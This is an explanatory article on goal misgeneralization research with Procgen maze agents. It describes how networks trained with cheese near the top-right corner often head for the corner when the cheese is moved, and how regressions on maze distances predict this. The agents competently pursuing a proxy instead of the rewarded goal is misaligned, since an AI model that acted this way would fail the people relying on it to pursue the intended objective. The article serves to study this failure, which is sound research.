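# Maze-solving agents that head for the corner instead of the cheese

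## The maze task and the agents trained on it

Two teams of researchers have studied small neural networks that learned to steer a mouse to cheese in computer-generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, some networks still steered the mouse to the corner, while others steered it to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

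AI safety researchers use the result as a small example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The agents come from *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Koch, Langosco and colleagues wanted to show the phenomenon in a real trained system, after several years in which people had mostly argued about it in the abstract. They were worried about more capable systems, because a system that competently pursues the wrong thing becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, while an incompetent one can do damage only by accident.

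A reworked version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), appeared at a machine learning conference a year later, with David Krueger as an additional author. (The first author is the same Lauro Langosco.) The paper replaced the earlier phrase "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization", a term taken from the researcher Rohin Shah that has stuck. The other team, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), trained none of the agents it analysed. For *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, they used the existing networks, picked one for close study, and asked when it goes to the cheese and what happens inside it when it does.

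### The game

Maze is one of 16 simple video games in the Procgen Benchmark. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built the benchmark to find out whether game-playing agents learn a skill or just memorise the levels they practise on (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The games are procedurally generated, which means a program creates each level from a random number, so the supply of new levels is practically endless.

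In Maze, the player is a mouse and the level contains one piece of cheese. The mazes range in size from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. The program generates them with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off from its neighbours, goes through the walls in random order, and removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. In the finished maze, every open square connects to every other and there are no loops. There is therefore exactly one shortest path between any two squares, and any other route involves walking into a dead end and back out. Most of the later analysis relies on this property.

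The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The benchmark gives all its games the same 15 action slots, so several do the same thing in Maze, such as the three that mean "left" and the seven that do nothing. Reaching the cheese yields a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Episodes also have a time limit, which *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) gives as 500 steps.

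### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when something good happens, and adjusts itself so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. Here the only reward is at the cheese, and nobody shows the agent a correct route, so at first it has to find the cheese by chance.

The mixture of maze sizes probably helps a great deal with that. A mouse moving at random soon reaches the cheese in a 3×3 maze but almost never does in a large one. When Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on a single hand-picked hard maze, its average score was still zero after 200 million steps. With a wide spread of levels, the easy ones can act as a curriculum for the hard ones.

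Koch and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this kind of task. The network has two outputs. One is the policy, which turns the current image of the maze into probabilities over moves. The other is an estimate of how much reward lies ahead, which is used in training but not to pick moves. The program runs many mazes in parallel for 256 steps each, and the algorithm then reviews the moves. If a move led to more reward than estimated, the update raises its probability in similar situations, and if it led to less, the update lowers it.

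"Proximal" refers to a brake on these updates. Take the ratio of a move's new probability to its old one:

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{move} \mid \text{image})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{move} \mid \text{image})}$$

With the team's setting of 0.2, raising $r$ above 1.2 brings no further benefit for a move that turned out well, and lowering $r$ below 0.8 brings none for a move that turned out badly. These limits make it hard for one lucky episode to change the policy drastically.

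The algorithm discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese 100 steps away counts for about 90% as much as cheese right next to the mouse. This gives the agent a mild reason to take short routes. The discount applies to steps along the corridors, and nothing in the reward depends on the straight-line distance to the cheese.

The network is small by current standards, with about 3.5 million adjustable numbers. Its input is a 64×64-pixel colour image of the entire maze, so each square of a 25×25 grid is about two and a half pixels wide. Fifteen convolutional layers process the image, each sliding a set of small filters over the whole picture. The design follows an earlier network called IMPALA but leaves out its memory, so each move depends only on the current image. That shouldn't be a handicap in this game, since the image shows everything relevant: the walls, the mouse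 and the cheese.

Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, an average of about 2,000 steps per maze. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Cobbe and colleagues had found that agents trained on a few hundred levels do much worse on new ones, and that closing the gap can take as many as 10,000 levels. An agent trained on 100,000 mazes has therefore very likely learned to navigate mazes in general, so if it fails to reach the cheese in a new maze, poor navigation is probably not the reason.

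### Moving the cheese

In the original game, the cheese can appear anywhere in the maze. Koch and colleagues changed the training version so that the cheese was always at the top right, then tested the agent on the original. They credit the idea to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had earlier proposed a similar maze experiment. In his proposal, an agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, which is marked by a green arrow. The experimenter then moves the arrow to see whether the agent goes to the arrow or to the end of the maze. Hubinger's hypothetical agent fails by going to the arrow, whereas the agent in the cheese experiment is rewarded for reaching the cheese and fails by going to the corner.

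The intended objective is what the training reward was for, in this case reaching the cheese. A proxy is a feature that went along with reward during training but can stop doing so later, in this case the top-right corner. As long as the cheese is in that corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" produce the same moves and the same reward, so watching the agent in its training mazes can't reveal which describes it better. The test mazes put the cheese elsewhere, so the two goals can lead to different moves.

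The experiment is interesting mainly because its outcome differs from ordinary failure. An agent that bumps into walls in an unfamiliar maze, goes back and forth in a corridor, and runs out of time shows what *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls capability misgeneralization, meaning that the policy is incompetent outside the conditions of its training. Conference slides by Langosco, Koch and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives its usual image with the contrast altered. An agent that makes the right turn at every fork in an unfamiliar maze and arrives at an empty corner also collects no reward, but its navigation skill has carried over well.

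The reward was correct. The game rewards the agent for reaching the cheese in both training and testing, so an agent that ends up in the corner scores badly by the same standard it was trained on. This differs from the better-known failure in which a designer rewards the wrong behavior and the agent learns it.

Talk of what an agent "pursues" can sound like a claim about the inside of the network. Koch and colleagues mean something weaker. On their usage a system has an objective if describing it as pursuing that objective is useful for predicting what it does, whether or not anything in the network stands for the objective. (The published version adds a formal test for goal-directed behaviour.)

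If the cheese and the corner always coincided in training, nothing favoured one over the other, so the agent arguably made no mistake by heading for the corner. Koch and colleagues accept this and say it is why the problem is hard. Complicated environments are full of features that accompany reward, and designers will seldom know about all of them, let alone vary each one separately. This leaves the question of which feature the network learns to pursue when training doesn't distinguish between them. They guess that the corner wins because heading for it takes a simple set of moves, up and to the right. That explanation better fits their experiment with CoinRun, a platform game from the same benchmark, in which the agent learned to run to the far right of the level, past the coin it was supposed to collect. In a maze, the way to the top right often leads down or left for a while, so the agent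 must have learned a good deal more than a preferred direction.

### Two agents that are easy to confuse

The objection applies fully only to the agent in the 2021 experiment (the "fixed-corner agent"), whose cheese was in the top-right corner of every training maze. It could have earned all its rewards without using the cheese's yellow pixels. Koch and colleagues report that when the cheese is placed at random, the agent ignores it and still goes to the corner.

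After the first preprint, Krueger suggested varying how far from the corner the cheese could be in training. This led to a series of networks, each trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right block of n×n squares. Mini and colleagues count 15 networks, with n running from 1 to 15. How well a network reaches cheese outside its training block depends on the size of that block. Mini and colleagues used the n = 5 network, called the 5×5 agent, for most of their analysis. In its training mazes, the cheese was on a random open square in the top-right 5×5 block.

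A policy that always walked to the exact corner and waited there would have missed the cheese in many of the 5×5 agent's training mazes, so training encouraged the agent to make some use of the cheese's location, at least over the last few steps. In the smallest mazes, a 5×5 block covers the whole maze, so the corner would have been a poor guide to the cheese's location. When the cheese is placed anywhere in the maze, the 5×5 agent behaves differently from the fixed-corner agent. It goes to the cheese in some mazes, heads towards the top right in others, and occasionally ends up at neither.

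Retellings often merge the two agents into one whose cheese was always in the corner during training but which sometimes goes for the cheese anyway. No such agent appears in the 2021 preprint. Some wording in the literature encourages the mistake. Mini and colleagues, for example, write in a picture caption that the 5×5 agent's training cheese was "always in the top right corner", though elsewhere in the paper they give the 5×5 block. Learning only the proxy would explain the fixed-corner agent's behaviour, but the 5×5 agent's behaviour needs some further explanation, which is why most of the later work is about it.

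### The decision square

Only some mazes can show whether an agent is heading for the cheese or the top-right corner. In one such maze, five squares by five, the mouse starts at the bottom left. A corridor leads two squares up the left-hand side to a fork. One branch continues up two more squares to a dead end in the top-left corner, where the cheese is. The other turns right, crosses the maze along the middle row, and then climbs the right-hand side to the top-right corner, six steps from the fork. The first two moves are the same for either goal, but at the fork the mouse must take one branch or the other. Because the maze has no loops, a mouse that turns right will not reach the cheese later by another route.

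Mini and colleagues use the term "decision square" for the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate. A maze has no decision square if the cheese lies on the only path to the corner. In such a maze, an agent heading for the corner reaches the cheese on the way, which ends the episode and earns the full reward even if the agent has no interest in cheese. Reaching the cheese there shows only that the agent can walk towards the corner. A plain count of how often an agent gets the cheese includes these mazes and so overstates its interest in cheese. Mini and colleagues therefore exclude them when they look for the features that influence the agent's choice.

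## How often the agents reach cheese outside the corner

### From a single square to a 15×15 block

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained fixed-corner agents from several random starting points and found that they consistently ignored the cheese.

An agent heading for the corner will still reach some cheese by chance along the way. In CoinRun, the team estimated how often an agent would run into a coin it couldn't see, and compared the real agents against that rate. The maze scores should be read with similar caution because they can include cheese reached by chance.

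Krueger suggested larger training regions, which make the corner an imperfect guide to the cheese. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues took agents trained with regions from 1 to 16 squares wide and tested them on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. (Mini and colleagues count only 15 agents.) The wider the region, the more often the agents reached the cheese. But they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, which the team found somewhat surprising.

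Part of the improvement comes from the test getting easier, because an agent with a wide training region has already seen cheese in many of the places where the test puts it. The game draws the maze size uniformly from 3×3 to 25×25. Passages and walls are both one square wide, so the width is always an odd number, which leaves twelve sizes. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any open square, the overlap between training and testing works out roughly like this:

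| Training region | Maze sizes it covers completely | Test mazes with cheese outside it | Behaviour in test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | none | over 95% | ignores the cheese |
| 2×2 | none | about 95% | doesn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block |
| 3×3 | 3×3 | about 85% | pursues distant cheese in some mazes |
| 5×5 | 3×3 and 5×5 | about 70% | reaches the cheese in about 70% of mazes that force a choice |
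| 15×15 | 3×3 to 15×15 | about 20% | usually reaches the cheese, with occasional misses |

The 2×2 agent behaves much like the fixed-corner agent, and Mini and colleagues left both out of their statistics because neither pursued distant cheese. The maze layout may explain the similarity. The square diagonally next to the corner is always wall, so in a 2×2 region the cheese is either in the corner or right beside it. Every possible cheese position lies on the path to the corner if the corner is a dead end, and the cheese is at most one step past the corner if it has two openings. An agent could do very well in those mazes by walking to the corner and trying the neighbouring squares.

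With a 3×3 region, the cheese can now be on a separate branch near the corner, and in the smallest mazes it can be anywhere. This is also the smallest region size at which the agents show interest in distant cheese. These changes may coincide partly by chance, as Mini and colleagues had only one network for each region size.

Alex Turner, who supervised the study by Mini and colleagues, looked for failures of the 15×15 agent, at the other end of the series, and found a few videos in which the mouse didn't go to the cheese. He recalled, but wasn't sure, that it had gone up and to the right. A reader had guessed that this agent would get the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner called that a nice prediction and pointed to the published curve, so the true figure is presumably close to that. But the cheese is somewhere new to this agent in only about a fifth of the test mazes, so its failure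 rate in those mazes could be noticeably higher than its overall rate.

### Why the corner is a workable proxy

In a 25×25 maze from the 5×5 agent's training, the mouse needs at least 40 moves to get from the bottom left to the nearest square of the top-right block. According to Peli Grietzer, who did most of the team's statistics, the decision square lies inside the block in almost every training maze. In those mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner are the same until the mouse reaches the block. When the mouse gets the reward, the training algorithm makes those shared moves more likely, whether the network produced them by locating the cheese or the corner.

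The two rules differ only near the end, and only if the cheese is down a side branch. In those cases, training favours a policy that uses the cheese's position. But the cheese and the corner are usually both only a few steps away by then, so a rule as narrow as "turn towards the cheese when both it and the corner are close" could be enough.

The argument depends on how often the decision square is inside the block, and Grietzer says the team hadn't formally checked this. The decision square may sometimes be outside, because two squares in the block can be close together in the picture but separated by a wall, with the only route between them leading a long way back through the maze. If the cheese is on one side of the wall and the corner on the other, the mouse has to choose the right branch long before it gets near either.

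One reader raised this possibility before the results were public. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, had asked people to guess what the team would find. Shard theory is his view that training gives an agent several drives whose strength depends on the situation. The reader pointed out that if two long branches both ended in the top right, the network would have to work out which one contained the cheese, but the reader didn't know how rare such mazes were. If they were common, training would have rewarded the agent for finding cheese at long range, and its lapses in the test would be harder to explain.

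The agent also learned something about cheese away from the corner from the small mazes that the 5×5 block covers completely. These are the 3×3 and 5×5 mazes, two of the twelve maze sizes, so they should make up about a sixth of the training set, or nearly 17,000 mazes. But a 5×5 maze has only 17 open squares, so the cheese is never more than 16 steps from the mouse. The network could learn from these mazes to find nearby cheese in any direction, but not to cross a large maze for it.

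The training mazes also showed the cheese in only part of the image. The game puts small mazes in the middle of the picture and fills the space around them with wall, so the cheese appears near the centre of the image in a small maze and towards the top right in a large training maze. Across the twelve maze sizes, the 5×5 agent's training images never had cheese in the left two-fifths or the bottom two-fifths, where test mazes often put it. The network applies the same convolutional filters across the whole image, so it can probably still detect cheese in those places, but it was never trained to respond to cheese there.

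### When an agent learns a proxy

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn a robust skill. Otherwise, reinforcement learning tends to produce memorised sequences of moves, and the agent fails in a new maze. Second, some proxy must correlate with reward during training but not afterwards. The correlation during training follows from the agent's success, because an agent that collects nearly all the reward must be pursuing something that correlates with it.

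The maze experiment meets both conditions, since the agents learned the skill from 100,000 different mazes and the corner served as a proxy for the cheese. But the conditions aren't sufficient, because an agent could learn to pursue the cheese under them too. The team also considers them weak, since almost every real task requires diverse training and has many proxies. The result then depends mostly on which goal is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm.

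They suggest two reasons why an agent might learn this proxy. It may depend on simpler features, or on features the network already tends to learn. It may also be "denser", meaning that the agent encounters it more often than the intended goal and so gets more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selects for reproductive success but has produced humans who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. They also cite earlier research in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it.

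Neither reason clearly explains the maze result. The mouse needs to reach the corner only once per episode, and the same is true of the cheese, so the corner doesn't seem any denser. Density better fits another of their experiments, in which an agent rewarded only for opening chests learned to collect keys, including ones it had no use for. Simplicity doesn't obviously favour the corner either. The cheese is a small patch of distinctive yellow, the kind of thing a convolutional filter detects easily. The top-right open square's position in the image depends on the size of the maze, and Grietzer notes that identifying the square takes "sophisticated global computations".

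A second maze experiment in the same paper shows how hard such preferences are to predict from the reward. The team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to get to the gem. It navigated well, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. The reward in training was equally consistent with following colour or shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network, the training algorithm or the way the objects look on screen.

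### The 5×5 agent in new mazes

By the end of training, the 5×5 agent reached the cheese in practically every training maze, so its misses in test mazes don't come from unfinished training. Ulisse Mini also trained a new network the same way, and its average reward quickly climbed to the maximum and stayed there.

In the test mazes, the agent usually gets the cheese when it has to choose between the cheese and the corner. In the team's first analysis of 10,000 random mazes, it got the cheese in 69.1% of those with a decision square. For the later paper, Mini and colleagues again sampled 10,000 mazes, ran the agent once in each, and kept 5,239 of them. The agent got the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes they kept.

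Accounts differ on how the 10,000 mazes were reduced to 5,239. Mini and colleagues say they excluded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 block, where the agent had seen it in training. Grietzer, writing about the same 5,239 mazes, mentions only the first rule. TurnTrout specified both in an earlier list of predictions, so the paper's account is probably right. If so, the sample contains no 3×3 or 5×5 mazes, since every square in those mazes falls within the block.

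The later success rate is slightly higher than the first, for which the team mentions only the decision-square rule. The second rule ought to lower the rate, because it removes easy cases, but the difference is small enough that sampling may account for much of it.

The 71.4% applies only to the mazes that Mini and colleagues kept, not to random mazes in general. The 4,761 they left out are mostly ones where the agent should do well, because the cheese is either on the way to the corner or in the familiar block. If the agent got the cheese in all of those, its success rate over the full 10,000 would be about 85%.

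The published rates also measure only how often the mouse got the cheese, and the other 28.6% of runs did not all end in the corner. Mini and colleagues note that in some mazes the agent goes to neither place, but they don't say how many.

### Reading a whole maze at once

A single run shows only the agent's moves along one route, and those moves are partly random because the program draws each one from the network's probabilities. The team therefore drew what they call vector fields. They put the mouse on every open square of a maze, ran the network on each image, and drew an arrow for its preferred direction. The network has no memory, so its output doesn't depend on how the mouse got to the square.

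The arrow has a horizontal part $x$ and a vertical part $y$:

$$x = P(\text{right}) - P(\text{left}), \qquad y = P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down})$$

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.7 to moving right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.1 to staying put. Then $x$ is 0.6 and $y$ is −0.04, so the arrow is fairly long and points almost straight to the right. The path of arrows from the bottom-left square shows where the mouse is likely to go, and the other arrows show what it would do if it started elsewhere in the maze.

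The plots leave out some information, because the five probabilities add up to 1 and so take four numbers to specify, while the arrow has only two. A mouse that is equally likely to go left or right gets no arrow, and neither does one that is certain to stay put. A short arrow at a fork can therefore mean either that the network is split between the branches or that it tends to stop there.

### Some example mazes

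The program generates each maze from a number called its seed. In seed 1,442, the cheese is in the top right and the arrows lead straight to it, much as they would in a training maze. The mazes from seeds 26,307 and 95,942 are less like the training mazes, with the cheese at the bottom centre in one and in the bottom-right corner in the other. The arrows still lead to it in both, so the 5×5 agent can go to cheese that is a long way from the top right.

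In seed 59,195, the cheese is in the bottom left and the arrows mostly lead away from it, towards the top right. Even when the mouse is only three squares above the cheese, it heads for the corner. Three squares is close, so a single fixed radius can't fully explain when the agent goes for the cheese. One of TurnTrout's readers had predicted that it would go to the top right by default but turn to the cheese within about five squares, perhaps with a sharp cut-off. Another expected a distance threshold that varied with the direction of the cheese.

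Other mazes look more like the readers' predictions. In seed 89,109, the agent goes to the cheese only from right next to it, and from everywhere else it heads for the top centre of the maze. In seed 89,327, the arrows near the cheese also lead to it, and those elsewhere lead to the top centre. In mazes like these, the agent reaches the cheese only if its route passes close enough. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later follow-up, likewise found that the cheese affects the agent's behaviour only in certain parts of the maze.

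Seed 0 is harder to classify because the agent can end up at neither the cheese nor the corner. The cheese is on the left, and the agent goes to it when the mouse is nearby. Otherwise, the agent heads towards the top right but settles on the right-hand side, well below the 5×5 block in the corner.

The team at first dismissed endings like this as exceptions because they expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal. After noticing the same thing in several other mazes, they concluded that the agent's goals were richer than those two. The seed 0 result could also mean that the agent is heading for a rougher target, such as the right-hand side or the end of a long corridor, which coincided with the top right in training. Either way, "goes to the corner" is shorthand for endings that are mostly, but not always, in the top-right block.

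The team picked these mazes by eye, so they can't show how common each pattern is. But they rule out both the idea that the agent ignores cheese outside the training region and the idea that it goes to any cheese within a fixed distance.

### Success by position of the cheese

Monte MacDiarmid, another member of the team, ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes, all with a decision square. He plotted how often it reached the cheese against the cheese's horizontal and vertical distance from the top-right corner, both for single squares and averaged over patches of 5×5 squares.

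In the patch that matches the training region, the agent reached the cheese every time. These mazes were new and had a genuine fork, so the agent must have been using the cheese's position and not just walking to the corner. Outside that patch, the agent was generally more likely to reach cheese near the corner than cheese far from it, but its success did not change linearly with the offset.

Some patches contain far more mazes than others, because cheese can be close to the corner in a maze of any size but far from it only in a large one. The patch with the fewest mazes had 35, which gives a margin of error of up to about 17 percentage points either way, so small differences between the outer patches could be due to chance.

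The overall pattern is hard to interpret because mazes with distant cheese are also larger on average, and they tend to involve longer walks and later forks. The agent might be less drawn to cheese that is far from the corner, or to cheese that is far from the mouse, or it might have more chances to take a wrong turn on a long walk. The plots can't separate these explanations, and MacDiarmid commented that the plots provide no direct evidence about causes.

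## Which features of a maze predict cheese or corner

MacDiarmid's plots did not separate the possible explanations, so the team used logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes that can weigh several features of a maze at once. They applied it to the 5×5 agent's runs in thousands of random mazes.

From watching videos of the agent, the researchers already had the impression that it gets the cheese more often when the decision square is close to the cheese, and when either the square or the cheese is close to the top-right corner. They also suspected that path distance and straight-line distance, which can differ a lot because of the walls, both matter.

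### One run per maze

Mini and colleagues used the 5,239 mazes described earlier, whose seeds they had drawn at random from the first million. For each maze, they had a set of distances and the outcome of one run.

The regression predicts only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so "corner" is again shorthand for every other ending.

A single run is also a noisy measure of what the agent tends to do. If the mouse would reach the cheese in 80% of runs of some maze, the best prediction for that maze is "cheese", which will still be wrong one time in five. This limits how accurate any prediction from maze features can be, and nobody has reported what the limit is. The team could have avoided much of the noise by using the network's move probabilities at the decision square, which they can compute exactly. Grietzer suspected that this would show at least one of the effects more clearly, but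 collecting the probabilities for thousands of mazes would have taken a lot of extra work.

### How the regression works

Logistic regression gives each maze a score, which is a weighted sum of its features, and converts the score into a probability. If $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the features and $p$ is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, then

$$z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

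The score $z$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A score of 0 means a 50% chance, 1.39 means 80% (odds of four to one), and −1.39 means 20%. The weights $b_1, b_2, \dots$ are the coefficients. A negative coefficient on a distance means that, with the other features held fixed, a greater distance goes with a lower chance that the agent reaches the cheese. The intercept $b_0$ is the score of a maze whose features are all zero.

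A computer finds the coefficients by searching for values that give high probability to what the mouse actually did. The team added a penalty on large coefficients, known as L1 regularization. The quantity to minimise is

$$-\sum_{i}\ln(\text{probability given to the outcome in maze } i) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j}|b_j|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty grows with the absolute size of each coefficient, a feature has to improve the predictions noticeably to earn a coefficient at all, and the L1 penalty often sets useless ones to exactly zero. This helps when many of the candidate features measure similar things.

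A regression can also pick up chance patterns in the mazes used to fit it. To guard against this, Mini and colleagues fitted each regression on a random 80% of the mazes and measured its accuracy on the other 20%, about 1,050 mazes. They repeated this with new random splits and averaged the results. When measuring accuracy, they counted a predicted probability above 50% as "cheese" and one below as "no cheese".

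The baseline is to always predict that the agent will get the cheese, which is correct for 71.4% of these mazes.

### Eleven candidate features

The team built ten of the features by combining two kinds of distance, straight-line and path, with five pairs of landmarks. The landmarks were the cheese, the decision square, the top-right open square of the maze, and the top-right 5×5 block. They first ran a separate regression on each feature by itself:

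| Distance between | Accuracy with straight-line distance | Accuracy with path distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and top-right 5×5 block | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Cheese and top-right square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Cheese and decision square | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square and top-right square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square and top-right 5×5 block | 70.8% | 70.8% |

The eleventh feature was the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left corner of the 25×25 game grid, including any padding around the maze. It reached 71.3%.

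The six features that beat the baseline are all distances to the cheese. Their coefficients are all negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when the cheese is farther from the corner or from the decision square. The best single feature is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 block. Before the results came out, one of TurnTrout's readers predicted that the mouse would be less likely to get cheese farther from that block.

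The top two features measure nearly the same thing, and their accuracies differ by about ten mazes in 5,239, so there is no reason to prefer one over the other. The choice between straight-line and path distance to the corner matters more, because straight-line distance is about four percentage points more accurate. Cheese just across a wall from the corner can be a very long walk from it, and predictions are better when they count such cheese as close to the corner.

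Mini and colleagues had already removed mazes with cheese in the 5×5 block, so the pattern can't simply reflect a difference between familiar and unfamiliar cheese positions. In the remaining mazes, the cheese was always somewhere this agent had never found it in a maze of that size, and the agent still reached it more often when it was closer to the corner.

The decision square's distance from the corner doesn't improve the predictions, however it is measured. The team had expected it to matter because decision squares far from the corner were probably rare in training, which might have made the agent less likely to turn towards the cheese there. On its own, the decision square's location is little use for predicting what the agent does, while the cheese's location is a fairly good predictor.

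Accuracy can miss a feature's real influence on the agent, though. If a feature lowered the chance of reaching the cheese from 80% in some mazes to 60% in others, the regression would still predict "cheese" in every maze and score the same as the baseline. A feature that fails the test may therefore have some effect, but not one large enough to make "no cheese" the more likely outcome in many mazes. The scores slightly below the baseline mean only that the regression predicted "no cheese" in a few held-out mazes and was wrong more often than right in those mazes.

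The eleventh feature, the cheese's distance from the bottom left, fails because it is a poor stand-in for closeness to the top right. The team included it because the network might respond to the cheese's position in the image, which is simpler to compute than its distance from a corner that moves with the size of the maze. In a full-size maze, cheese in the centre is about 17 squares from both corners. Cheese in the top-left corner is 24 squares from both, so this measure counts it as closer to the top right than cheese in the centre, when it is actually farther away. The cheese's position in the image may still matter, since another formula based on the same coordinates might have done better.

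### The first analysis and its odd fourth factor

The team had published a regression on several features in March 2023, before the paper. Grietzer fitted it on 8,000 random mazes and tested it on another 2,000. He began with all the features, then left out each in turn, and accuracy fell noticeably for four of them. A regression on just those four was as accurate as one on the full set. Dropping any of the four made it less accurate, and adding any of the others didn't help.

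The four-factor regression was right in 83.3% of the held-out mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese" in that sample. Its coefficients were:

- −2.786 for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square,
- −1.084 for the path distance from the decision square to the cheese,
- −0.623 for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese,
- +1.326 for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 block.

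The first three fit the impressions from the videos. Turner cared most about the third, because the only behavioural experiment he had proposed before the project was to check whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters after controlling for path distance. Someone who expected the agent to care only about discounted reward would have predicted no such effect, because the discount depends only on the number of steps.

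The fourth factor has a positive coefficient, which implies that with the other three distances held fixed, the agent is more likely to get the cheese when the fork is farther from the corner. The team had expected the opposite, and the coefficient was negative when Grietzer used this distance alone. They wrote that the result confused them and that they suspected the regression was too simple to capture how the features interact.

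When distance to the corner is the only feature in the regression, the agent reaches the cheese slightly less often if the corner is farther away. A reader suggested that a long walk to the corner might put the agent off the corner, just as a long walk to the cheese puts it off the cheese. If that were the main effect, the agent should reach the cheese more often when the corner is farther away, even with no other features in the regression.

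Holding the other distances fixed may matter more here. Suppose the cheese is 10 squares from the corner and the decision square is 6 squares from the cheese. The decision square can then be anywhere from 4 squares from the corner, if the cheese and the corner are in opposite directions from it, to 16 squares, if the cheese is directly between it and the corner. So among mazes that match on the other distances, the cheese and the corner are in roughly the same direction when the decision square is far from the corner. An agent that tends to move up and to the right might well reach the cheese more often in those mazes, without being any less attracted to a distant corner. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the team treated the positive sign in its follow-up as a by-product of correlations among the features.

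### The three-factor model

For the paper, Mini and colleagues dropped the fourth factor and kept the other three, whose coefficients had the same sign every time they refitted the regression. With only these three distances, the regression was right in 82.4% of held-out mazes. The fitted model is

$$z = 1.355 - 1.405\,c - 0.577\,s - 0.516\,d$$

where $c$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, $s$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d$ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

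The team must have rescaled the features before fitting, because these distances can't be in squares and steps. Suppose the cheese is 10 squares from the corner, 10 steps from the decision square and 5 squares from it in a straight line. In those units the score would be about −21, giving the agent less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the cheese, yet it got the cheese in 71.4% of mazes in the sample. Analysts usually rescale features by standardising them, which means subtracting the average from each value and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the values typically vary. Each feature then has an average of 0, and a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average. This is common before applying an L1 penalty, because otherwise the penalty depends on the units of measurement.

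Mini and colleagues don't mention standardising the distances, but the numbers fit it well. If the standardised distances roughly follow a bell curve, then after allowing for the close relationship between $s$ and $d$, these coefficients imply that the agent gets the cheese in about 71% of mazes, almost exactly the observed rate.

On this assumption, the model gives the following chances:

| Maze | Score $z$ | Chance of cheese |
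|---|---|---|
| All three distances average | 1.355 | 80% |
| Cheese one standard deviation nearer the corner | 2.760 | 94% |
| Cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner | −0.050 | 49% |
| Path from decision square to cheese one standard deviation longer | 0.778 | 69% |
| Both distances from decision square to cheese one standard deviation longer | 0.262 | 57% |

In an average maze, the agent has an 80% chance of reaching the cheese. The overall rate is lower, at 71.4%, because moving the cheese closer to the corner can raise that chance by at most 20 points, while moving it farther away can lower it by many more.

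Moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner lowers the agent's chance of reaching it from likely to about even. A similar increase in the path distance from the fork to the cheese has a much smaller effect. Because a longer path usually leads to cheese that is also farther away in a straight line, it is more realistic to increase both distances from the fork together. Even this lowers the chance by less than moving the cheese away from the corner.

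Mini and colleagues warn that the size of these coefficients is unreliable, and they put more weight on their signs and stability. For example, the coefficient for the distance from cheese to corner was −2.786 in the four-factor model and −1.405 in the three-factor model, which leaves out the odd fourth factor. Some of the difference may come from the different samples. But both models give this distance the largest coefficient by a wide margin, and it is also among the best predictors when used alone.

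### How much the three distances explain

Always guessing "cheese" is right in 71.4% of mazes, while the three-factor model, which uses three distances, is right in 82.4%. The error rate therefore falls from 28.6% to 17.6%, a reduction of nearly two-fifths. Across all 5,239 mazes, that would be about 920 errors instead of about 1,500. The best single feature removes about a fifth of the errors.

Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent's choice depends on the maze and isn't just random. The regression does rule out the simplest random account, in which the agent has the same 71% chance of going to the cheese in every maze, because then no feature of the maze could have helped predict its choice.

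Some of the remaining 17.6% must be due to the randomness of single runs, and some is probably due to features that the team didn't include. For example, the eleven candidates leave out the size of the maze and the length of the walk from the start to the decision square. Both could affect whether the mouse reaches the cheese, and both tend to increase with the cheese's distance from the corner, so the coefficient for that distance may include some of their influence. Each extra square of distance also changes the score by the same amount in the model, but the real relationship looks less regular in MacDiarmid's plots. Running the agent many times in each maze would show how much of the error is chance and how much a better model could remove.

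### A long detour and a short one

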